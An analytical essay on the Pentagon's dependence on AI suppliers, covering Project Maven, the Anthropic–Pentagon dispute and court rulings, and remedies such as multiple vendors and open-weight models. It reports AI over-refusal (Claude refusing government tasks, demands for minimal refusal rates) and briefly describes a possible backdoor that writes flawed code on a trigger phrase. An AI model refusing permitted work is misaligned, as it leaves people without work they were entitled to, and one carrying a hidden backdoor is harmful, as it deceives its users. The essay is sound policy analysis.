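Project Maven, which began in 2017 by using AI to find objects in drone video, is the clearest example of how these advantages build up. American drones were filming far more than anyone could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), an interview with the journalist Katrina Manson, describes a case in which the Pentagon had five people watching a screen all day and they still missed things. Google was the main industry partner until 2018, when thousands of its employees protested and the company decided not to continue.

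Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led the project, had wanted something much larger from Google, a digital map of the whole battlefield on which officers could click a white dot and get the coordinates to attack it. Manson calls this "a kind of Google Earth for war". After Google left, Cukor took the idea to Palantir, while Microsoft, Amazon and others supplied AI for the project. In 2018 Maven was a narrow tool that few people relied on, so the Pentagon could replace its main partner without giving up much.

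The Maven Smart System, which grew out of Cukor's idea, is much harder to replace. All the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations, use it. It takes in about 179 streams of data, including intercepted signals and satellite images. According to Toh and Mullins, the streams also include material from data brokers and the open web. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes users planning a strike by clicking and dragging inside one program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

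The system improved through use in war. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, an American targeting team in Europe had to adapt the AI to a snowy battlefield full of tanks. Staff gathered more satellite images, called Microsoft and Amazon to ask for better versions, and had the models retrained overnight. A company that had not taken part in this work would find it hard to gain the same experience later.

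Toh and Mullins object that taxpayers funded the system's development but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. This is less scandalous than it sounds, because the government paid to adapt software Palantir already had, and the company says it lost more than $5 billion building its main products. It would still have been wise to settle in advance who owned the additions, and in particular whether another firm could take over the connections to those 179 streams.

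Maven has since become a "program of record", which gives Palantir a long-term place in the Pentagon's budget, according to *The rise of the military-technology complex* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The article cites an estimate that Palantir has received at least $1.4 billion from the Pentagon since 2008. That total is a tiny share of even one year's budget of nearly $1 trillion, but spending is a poor measure of dependence because every headquarters can need an inexpensive product during a war.

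There is no public evidence of a ready substitute for Maven, and moving every command off it would probably take years. Unlike Google in 2018, Palantir has strong commercial reasons to keep serving the Pentagon, but the Pentagon would have little leverage if the company's interests changed. Toh and Mullins think renting also limits the military's ability to oversee the models and data behind its decisions. The AI models inside Maven come from other companies, which have their own usage restrictions.

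### What is known about Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Manson reports that Anthropic's Claude also sped up the steps leading to a decision, though it did not find targets in images.

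On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children (Torpey, 2026, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*). Iranian state media put the toll at 182. American officials have told reporters that the United States was responsible and that old intelligence was at least partly to blame. According to a CNN report carried by KEYT, the military had listed the site as a Revolutionary Guards naval base. Semafor found that satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who did not compare them with older pictures had little reason to doubt the listing. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, from The Decoder, reports that the military also missed a note identifying the building as a school.

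Maven's role is disputed. In March, Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI. In September, according to Torpey, officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that over-reliance on Palantir's technology was one of a series of preventable failures. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. These accounts may be compatible. If the target database was wrong, Maven could have worked as intended and still presented a school as a base, and officers in a hurry could have trusted it too readily. But nobody has published the records that would show what the officers saw on their screens.

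An officer from outside Central Command, which ran the campaign, submitted a first draft of the findings in April. Lawmakers say the command then held on to the report, according to Egypt Independent. An official explained that the failures went back years and needed more examination.

Relying too heavily on a program's answers is a different problem from depending on its supplier. Building Maven in-house would not have corrected the entry, because the faulty databases belonged to the government and the Defense Intelligence Agency oversaw them. Dependence on the supplier matters more afterwards, when investigators need the system's records and someone who can explain them. If only Palantir's engineers can explain the records, the inquiry depends on a company with an interest in the result.

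Palantir has begun to emphasise the protection of civilians in its sales pitch (TIME, *Palantir's New Pitch*, 2026). But an analysis of Maven's first use in Somalia found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians, and found that harm increased after its introduction (Shabibi, *Maven's dawn*, 2026). The increase is weak evidence against the software, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017.

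### The case for relying on companies

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, and Bryon Kroger, whose firm Rise8 helps agencies write their own software, think the Pentagon worries too much about lock-in. *Reflections on Software Lock-In at the Defense Department* (Sankar and Kroger, 2024) is mainly about platforms, the shared tools on which programmers build applications. Sankar and Kroger acknowledge a commercial stake, though they sell different things.

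Their first argument is cost. An agency may expect to run its own platform with 20 people, which comes to about $7 million a year at $175 an hour. In Kroger's experience, such teams soon need ten times as many people, or $70 million a year. A company can spread that expense over many customers, and the two estimate that a subscription would save 50 to 75 per cent. These are sellers' figures for an unnamed project, but spreading costs in this way also made commercial chips cheaper than military ones. Large customers can also get discounts. In July 2026 the Pentagon combined its Oracle licences in a $7 billion deal that it expected to save $441 million, according to *Oracle awarded 10-year $7 billion Pentagon deal to supply Department of War* (Collins, 2026). That is a saving of only about 6 per cent, in exchange for a ten-year commitment.

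Their second argument is speed. A home-made platform can take five to ten years to mature, while companies improve theirs constantly. They cite a program for planning refuelling flights, written by the Air Force's own Kessel Run, that saved the Air Force $214,000 a day, so each day's delay would have wasted that much. The example supports their advice to buy the platform and write the application, but it also shows that agencies need good programmers of their own.

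They are most persuasive when they argue that every choice involves some lock-in. An agency that builds its own system can end up dependent on it and on the few people who understand it. They advise managers to compare the cost of switching with the cost of staying flexible, and to treat a switch that takes two days very differently from one that would take two decades.

Suppose, for example, that leaving a cloud would cost $100 million, that more portable software would reduce this to $20 million, and that there is a 10 per cent chance of having to leave. Portability is then worth up to $8 million, which is 10 per cent of the $80 million it would save. On these numbers, an agency that spends $30 million to avoid lock-in is wasting money, as Sankar and Kroger say.

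But the calculation leaves out how much more a supplier can charge a customer that would find it expensive to leave. If leaving would cost $100 million, the supplier can charge almost $100 million more than its rivals before the customer would save money by switching. If leaving would cost only $20 million, the supplier can overcharge by no more than that. Making a system portable can therefore save an agency more than it costs, even if the agency never moves. The joint cloud contract gives some protection against overcharging, because NAVSEA could check Microsoft's offer against a catalogue of agreed prices. It gives no protection against 36 months of disruption, and 15 programmes were already using the system by the time NAVSEA put that figure in writing.

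## Dependence on companies' models, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

An agency could own its computers and control its data but still depend on a company for its AI model. Customers also depend on the makers of ordinary software, but less so. Customers can use Word to write a letter about anything, and those with a permanent licence can keep using an old copy for ten years. A frontier model may refuse a task because of its subject, and a year-old copy may be far worse than the current one.

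### What the maker of a model controls

Most leading AI companies keep their models' weights secret, so a customer cannot retrain a model itself or have another firm do so. The company decides during training what the model will refuse. It also decides how long to sell each version, and companies regularly withdraw old models from their online services. An agency with a copy on an isolated network keeps it after a withdrawal, but its right to use the copy still depends on the contract.

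Anthropic's March 2026 lawsuit against the Pentagon produced the clearest public account of what a supplier can do inside a classified network. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic trains Claude to follow certain values. In the ordinary version, automatic safeguards also check for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and customers must accept a usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. It cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

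| What Anthropic might want to do | Ordinary online Claude | Claude Gov on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Detect harmful requests | Yes, with automatic safeguards | No |
| Stop a request as it arrives | Sometimes | No |
| Change or switch off the model in use | Yes | No |
| Train the next version to refuse a task | Yes | Yes, but the Pentagon tests each version before approving it |
| Forbid a use by contract | Yes | Yes, but Anthropic cannot see or prevent a violation |

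A refusal that Anthropic has trained into the weights still works on a classified network, because it is part of the model itself.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote on 2 March 2026 that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic answered that an installed model is fixed and that the company has no way to reach it. The Pentagon produced no evidence against this, and its lawyers later told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern".

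The remaining concern was that Anthropic might train the next version to behave differently in some situation without the Pentagon noticing. Anthropic replied that cloud companies and the Pentagon test every new model, and that the Pentagon chooses when to install it. That answer is good but incomplete, because testers can try only a small sample of what people might ask. The same is true of every supplier's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" AI, which left the question of whether officials trusted the company.

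The appeals court that heard Anthropic's second case rejected the idea of the Pentagon keeping its existing copy of a model to avoid unwelcome changes. It wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The court was right about the drawback, since models improve so fast that a fixed copy soon falls behind.

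### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The Pentagon's security agency vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a top secret clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI received agreements with the same maximum value that summer.

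Anthropic's usage policy for defence work was looser than its ordinary one. For example, it permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) illustrates what autonomous warfare could mean: Claude identifies a military target by itself, decides that the conditions for an attack are met, and launches the weapon.

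The dispute started in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. Michael and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December until early March.

The disagreement became harder to settle in January. American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. According to press reports in the court record, Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir about how Anthropic's technology had been used in the operation. Michael wrote that such questioning made officials doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

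In the 9 January memorandum that set the 30-day target for new models, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. Anthropic's two restrictions now conflicted with a department-wide rule.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to the undisputed account of an Anthropic executive who was there, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, Hegseth would either designate the company a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

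Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received a letter about it on 4 March. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing that "we are very close here". Anthropic did not receive the determination under the second law until 19 March, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026).

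The formal designation was narrower than Hegseth's post. It stops contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, as MeriTalk explains. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told the San Francisco court that the designation at issue there would not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, or even from using it under a general licence to write software for a national security system. The government also conceded that no law supported Hegseth's wider ban, but did not withdraw the ban.

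### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon's argument has five premises:

1. Elected leaders and the officials they appoint decide how to use the armed forces, within the law.
2. A supplier that forbids lawful uses takes part of that decision for itself.
3. Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves and could train its objections into a later version.
4. A model that refuses a task or behaves unexpectedly could make a military operation fail.
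5. Contractors also build Claude into their systems, so ending the Pentagon's own contract would not remove the risk.

The Pentagon concludes that it may exclude Anthropic from its whole supply chain.

Amodei accepted the first premise in his statement of 26 February. The second depends on how much Anthropic would have controlled in practice. Even with only two banned uses, someone has to decide what counts as autonomous warfare and when to allow an exception. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission. If that is true, the objection is serious, because an officer facing a missile attack has no time to call a supplier. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but even a rare exception could matter a great deal in an emergency.

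The known evidence for the fourth premise is modest. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit wrote that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Still, a military buyer should not have to wait for a failure in combat before it acts. The court emphasized the "deeply sobering prospect" of models shutting down during important operations (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

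The point about contractors is also reasonable. The appeals court accepted that examining every main contractor's use of Claude would have been slow, expensive and uncertain. Lin thought ordinary purchasing rules could deal with subcontractors, and noted that Michael had not cited subcontractors in his memo as a reason for the designation.

### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's argument also has five premises:

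1. Current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human control.
2. AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways that lawmakers did not foresee, so a use can be lawful and still be wrong.
3. A company may decline to sell its product for such uses, and a customer that disagrees can buy from someone else.
4. Anthropic was open about its limits and cannot interfere with an installed model, so it is not a saboteur.
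5. The government designated the company to punish it for public criticism.

Anthropic concludes that the Pentagon could have ended its contract but had no right to label it a security risk.

The premise about weapons is plausible, since all current models make mistakes and a mistake in a weapon could kill people. Anthropic knows its model better than any customer does, but the Pentagon knows its weapons better than Anthropic does, can test the two together, and is responsible for the result. Anthropic would also lose this reason for refusing if models became reliable enough, as Amodei's emails about the limits of "these particular models" imply.

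The surveillance objection is different because it gets stronger as models improve. Agencies already buy phone location records without a warrant. A capable model could combine such records to show where each person goes and whom they meet, which once required more analysts than any agency had. "Any lawful use" is therefore a weak protection where the law has gaps. The Pentagon can fairly reply that Congress should close those gaps, because voters can remove their representatives but not a company's executives.

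The two sides were closer on the third premise than their public statements suggest. Lin found no dispute that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another one. But Claude was already in use for important classified work, so Anthropic's refusal put much more pressure on the Pentagon than an ordinary supplier's would have.

The best evidence of retaliation is what officials wrote. Michael wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon argued that it would have made the same decision if Anthropic had refused privately. That may be true, since Hegseth had demanded the contract term before Amodei publicly refused it. But it is hard to see why officials would list press coverage as a reason if it had played no part.

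Many outsiders supported Anthropic in the appeals court, including a former defence secretary, retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. The OpenAI and Google employees opposed the ban even though their companies stood to gain from it, but outside support doesn't show whether Anthropic is right on the law.

### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

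| | Section 3252 of the US military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate it |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
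| Early ruling | 26 March: suspended the designation | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: struck it down | 25 September: upheld it by 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that the government had punished the company for protected speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that an open disagreement about contract terms did not make a company an adversary that might commit sabotage.

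The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. The law required Hegseth to consider less drastic measures, but the records contain no discussion of any. The department's rules called for a risk assessment by its intelligence chief, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Lin thought Michael's friendly email of 4 March was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. This inference is persuasive but not conclusive, because Michael may have believed that a signed contract would remove most of the danger.

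Anthropic lost its claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. The ruling also left the Pentagon free to stop buying from the company by lawful means.

The Washington court was more deferential to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the second designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering with military AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

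In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, ruled for the Pentagon. The main issue was the word "manipulate", which the majority took to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, for good or bad reasons. The majority held that Anthropic fitted this definition because it controls what Claude will do and can thereby "deny" the Pentagon a function. Katsas wrote that the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

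The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It accepted that Amodei's views on AI safety were protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. It held that urgency justified giving notice after the exclusion. Even if the Pentagon should have given notice earlier, the majority thought the delay had done no harm, because Anthropic later put its case to Hegseth, who rejected it on 3 June.

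Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the law, in which "manipulate" appears alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously". She concluded from this wording and the law's history that Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. Anthropic had openly enforced its terms. She warned that, under the majority's reading, the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk being designated itself. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint on behalf of technology companies in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

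The majority has a respectable argument from the text, because the 2018 law covers "any person" and Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the listed acts. Henderson has the stronger argument about the consequences, because almost every software licence denies the customer something, such as extra users or the right to alter the program. A defence secretary would still have to find that an exclusion was necessary for national security and that milder measures would not work, but these requirements offer little protection if judges rarely question such findings. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

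The two rulings only partly conflict. Each covers a separate designation, and the Washington court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the courts disagreed about the motive behind the same events. Lin saw punishment for speech, while Katsas and Rao saw the result of a failed negotiation.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse bases this on only three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings for the executive, a small number to generalise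 from. The second designation remains in force.

### How long the Pentagon took to remove Claude

The removal offers a rare measure of how long a defence agency needs to replace a frontier model. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the appeals ruling, the Pentagon's chief information officer sent a memo on 6 March ordering its offices to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days at most. (Lin dates the memo to 5 March.) Counted from 6 March, the deadline was 2 September. On 10 September, day 188, the Pentagon estimated that about 90 per cent of the work had moved to other models.

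So the department narrowly missed its deadline. At the same average pace, the last tenth would have taken another three weeks, until about 1 October. This fits Vincent's report that the Pentagon was poised to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October. But the last tenth may have been harder, because offices tend to leave their most difficult systems until the end.

Some civilian agencies acted much faster. The personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it within about a week. They could do this without first finding a replacement, since a civil servant can usually work without a writing assistant. The Pentagon could not simply switch the model off, because it was using Claude in the Maven Smart System when the war with Iran began, the day after Trump's order.

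Replacing Claude took around seven months, about a fifth of the 36 months that the Navy's ship command expected to need to leave Microsoft's cloud. A model is easier to replace than a cloud because engineers can often send the same written request to a different model. They still have to rewrite instructions that suited the old model, check the new model's answers, reconnect other programs and get security approval.

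The Pentagon also switched under fairly good conditions. Top officials ordered the switch, other companies wanted the work, and Anthropic had offered to help. Above all, the installed copies kept running because Anthropic could not switch them off. But the department was also at war and contesting two lawsuits. Lin's March order had suspended one designation but expressly allowed the Pentagon to move to other suppliers.

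The 90 per cent figure does not show whether the replacements worked as well. Not every defence agency had lost interest in Anthropic. In April the company announced a powerful new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it, according to press reports cited by the federal district court for the Northern District of California.

Michael has acknowledged that relying on one model was a mistake. The Pentagon had created much of the problem itself by letting important work depend on Claude before it had a substitute ready, even though Anthropic's restrictions had been in its terms from the beginning.

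### What other companies accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Hours after the ban, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. The company accepted use for "all lawful purposes", but said the agreement still ruled out mass domestic surveillance, as well as directing autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. OpenAI said it would also keep control of its own safety systems.

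In a memo to his staff that soon leaked, Amodei called the agreed safety layer "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the customer, and the description is too harsh if OpenAI can decide which safeguards its models run with. But Anthropic's restrictions would have applied even to lawful uses, whereas OpenAI's limit on weapons depends largely on existing law and Pentagon policy. Relying on the law in this way avoids a dispute over who makes military policy, but it adds little protection where the law sets no limits.

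The eight companies that reached agreements for classified networks in May presumably accepted the "any lawful use" term as well, since Hegseth's January order required it in every AI contract. They have published few details, so outsiders cannot tell whether any negotiated exceptions.

A company can permit every lawful use in its contract and still deliver a model that refuses some lawful requests, because the refusals come from training. The Pentagon therefore also asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates".

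Defence agencies have good reasons to ask for models that refuse less often. A bomb disposal officer needs to know how a bomb works, and a model trained for the public may refuse to explain. Anthropic, too, trained Claude Gov to refuse less often. But a model that rarely refuses is also more likely to help with mistaken or unlawful requests, so its users have to catch more of those themselves.

People could also disagree about what counts as "minimal". If half a million people each made ten requests a day, a refusal rate of one in a thousand would produce 5,000 refusals a day. Most might be harmless mistakes that a user could fix by rewording the question, but a few might concern the kind of surveillance or weapon that Anthropic objected to. OpenAI's training would still largely determine which requests the model refused.

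## What governments can do about dependence

On 5 June 2026, three months after the Pentagon began removing Claude, President Trump signed a memorandum that combines many of the available remedies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors", which is only partly fair because the Pentagon signed its main agreement with Anthropic under Trump.

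In a memorandum, Trump told defence and intelligence agencies to buy AI from several companies, to use open-source models where they suit the work, and to build their own where a commercial product would not be appropriate. Agencies must also make sure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable a system or materially change it without the government's approval. The memorandum binds agencies but not companies, and it provides no money, so the expensive parts depend on Congress. Much of it consists of orders to write plans within 90 or 120 days.

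### Several suppliers at once

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, promised in May that the department would never again be "single-threaded" on one model, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026). He said he couldn't simply turn on a few other models because connecting one to a classified system takes a lot of work. Governments can do that work in advance, so that a second model is already approved and running when the first becomes unavailable.

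A government with several AI suppliers may still be unable to replace any one of them. Rand Waldron, an Oracle executive who sells cloud services to governments, said the Pentagon wanted to replace Anthropic "with four model providers". He expected different models to suit different jobs, such as writing code, managing supplies and choosing targets. If the Pentagon had only one model for each job, it would have no substitute when a supplier became unavailable.

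Suppose each supplier has a 10 per cent chance of withdrawing in a given year. If a government has two interchangeable models from different suppliers, the chance of losing both is 1 per cent, provided the withdrawals are independent. If one withdrawal in ten comes from something that affects both companies, such as a new contract rule that neither will accept, the chance rises to about 1.8 per cent. That is still much lower than 10 per cent, but a second supplier offers less protection when it uses the same chips as the first and its lawyers object to the same terms.

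Nobody has published what it costs to keep a backup AI system. An agency has to set one up and use it often enough to know that it works. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, a paper on countries without frontier labs, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recommend regularly practising the switch to a backup.

It is disputed whether the Pentagon now has an adequate replacement for Claude. In October, Toh and Mullins thought this was still unclear, but some of the press reports they rely on date from March, when the removal of Claude had only just begun.

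The June memorandum could also reduce the number of suppliers. It requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, even if they are subcontractors. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year. Agencies may therefore lose a supplier that sometimes objects to a use, even though it might have been a good backup for everything else.

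If the Pentagon had several interchangeable models, it would still rent most of its computing power. It would also be no closer to replacing Palantir's Maven Smart System, which holds the data the models work on.

### Models that an agency runs itself

An agency can also download an open-weight model, one whose maker publishes the weights, and run it on its own machines. The maker cannot withdraw or alter that copy, and the agency can retrain it to refuse less. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that open weights suit governments better than closed models because a government that has them "commands the capability on its own terms".

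The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the leading American ones. In July 2026, British and American government testers found a wide gap in hacking, though open models may have caught up at work such as summarising reports. Grogan had written that March that they had already caught up for most tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the hacking tests, which compared Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with the leading closed models. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten.

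In a second test, the models had to turn 41 recent flaws in browser software into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker chooses, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less out of them, but a defence agency with a specially permissive version might get as much as the testers did.

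The chips needed to run such a model are a small purchase for a defence ministry, although serving hundreds of thousands of people a day would take many more. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Just holding them takes 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips.

Trust is a bigger problem. An isolated network stops a Chinese model from sending secrets to China, but the model can still give bad answers. Someone could have trained it to write subtly flawed code whenever a certain phrase appears, and testers might never try that phrase. A government with the weights can examine the model more closely than it could a closed one, but nobody can read trillions of numbers the way a programmer reads source code.

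In July 2026, after reports that the US government might restrict Chinese open models, an association of small technology companies proposed a sensible distinction. The association accepted stricter rules for models that a company in a hostile country controls or operates remotely, but not for public weights that Americans run on their own machines. Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palantir and others argued that defenders need models as capable as their attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying on the opposite side that week. Both sides had a commercial interest, since NVIDIA sells chips to anyone who runs a model and the two labs sell access to closed ones.

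An open model ends the supplier's control over the copy an agency has, but not over the next version. Moonshot could stop publishing its weights, or the Chinese government could tell it to, leaving the agency with a model that fell further behind every month. An American company such as Reflection, which plans to publish its weights, would be easier to trust, but it could also change its plans.

### Public data systems, computers and expertise

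Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its ability to develop, maintain and oversee key parts of its AI infrastructure, above all the systems for the data that models learn from and turn into intelligence. The government would still buy commercial technology. They also admit, as few advocates of public alternatives do, that the government would have to accept inefficiency and high initial costs.

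Maven shows why it makes sense to start with data. If the government rather than Palantir owned the software layer that connects its data streams, companies could connect their models to it through a published interface. Replacing a model would still take months, as it did with Claude, but the connections would survive the change. The June memorandum orders agencies to set up joint exchanges for data and models, which could be a start, but it has no rule about who should own the software that links them.

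Governments can buy computers for AI if they have the money, but they need more than computers to build a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a cluster of 100,000 AI chips at $3 billion to $5 billion, and its power needs at 130 to 180 megawatts. A one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion, about 4 per cent of one year's American defence budget. The Pentagon could pay for that if Congress agreed, but the chips would lose value quickly as faster ones came out. It would also have to train a model, which is projected to cost $1 billion to $3 billion in late 2027, and the leading labs' know-how is not for sale. The computers would be more useful for running models that companies had already trained. Trump's memorandum orders a plan for high-security AI computing facilities and a place to test AI, if Congress provides the funds.

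Even an agency that never builds an AI model needs people who can judge one. A March commentary from CNAS (2026) argues that the government lacks the labs' understanding of how AI can fail, while the labs know too little about classified threats and the laws of war. Five hundred specialists at $500,000 a year each would cost $250 million a year, less than half the price of the El Capitan supercomputer. Agencies would also have to keep these specialists, which the Pentagon has struggled to do since at least the 1980s.

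Trump told agencies to use special hiring and pay rules and to start a reserve of outside AI experts the government could call on. A reserve is cheaper than permanent staff, but many of the best candidates presumably work for the companies whose products the government wants to check.

### Forcing a company to supply

When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic its deadline in February, he threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law passed during the Korean War. It lets the government place "rated" orders that a company must accept and fill before its other work. Deliberate refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, though the maximum fine is only $10,000.

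Whether the Act covers an AI company's usage restrictions is uncertain. Under the regulations, a supplier may reject a rated order for something it does not already supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its restrictions were regular terms, and that a version of Claude retrained to ignore them would be a new product. The government could have replied that it already used Claude Gov and wanted only one clause removed. Hegseth chose the supply chain risk designation instead, so no court had to decide whether the Act applied.

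In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. Congress could pass a clearer law for AI, perhaps one that lets the government demand, and pay for, a copy of a model's weights in an emergency.

Compulsion works best on things that already exist, such as chips, data centre time or a finished model. The next model depends on researchers who want to build it. When Google's employees protested against Project Maven, a government order might have kept the company in the project, but it could not have stopped the best engineers from resigning. A government that compels a lab to supply its current model might therefore get a worse model the next year.

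Officials can also use the Act to get information. In 2023 President Biden used it in an order that required companies training the largest models to report their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

### Testing models before release

Trump later revived part of that scheme as a voluntary arrangement. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the Commerce Department's AI centre examine their models before release, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements.

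On 2 June Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government early access to their most powerful models. The final order allows 30 days for the review, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the civilian cybersecurity agency were to design secret tests of hacking ability and decide which models are powerful enough for the order to cover. The order disclaims any power to require a licence, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

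The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, concerns how companies supervise themselves. (The administration now calls AI "super intelligence".) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: controls on each model, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members. None of these gives the government early access to a model. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start".

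Three proposals in Congress would go further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

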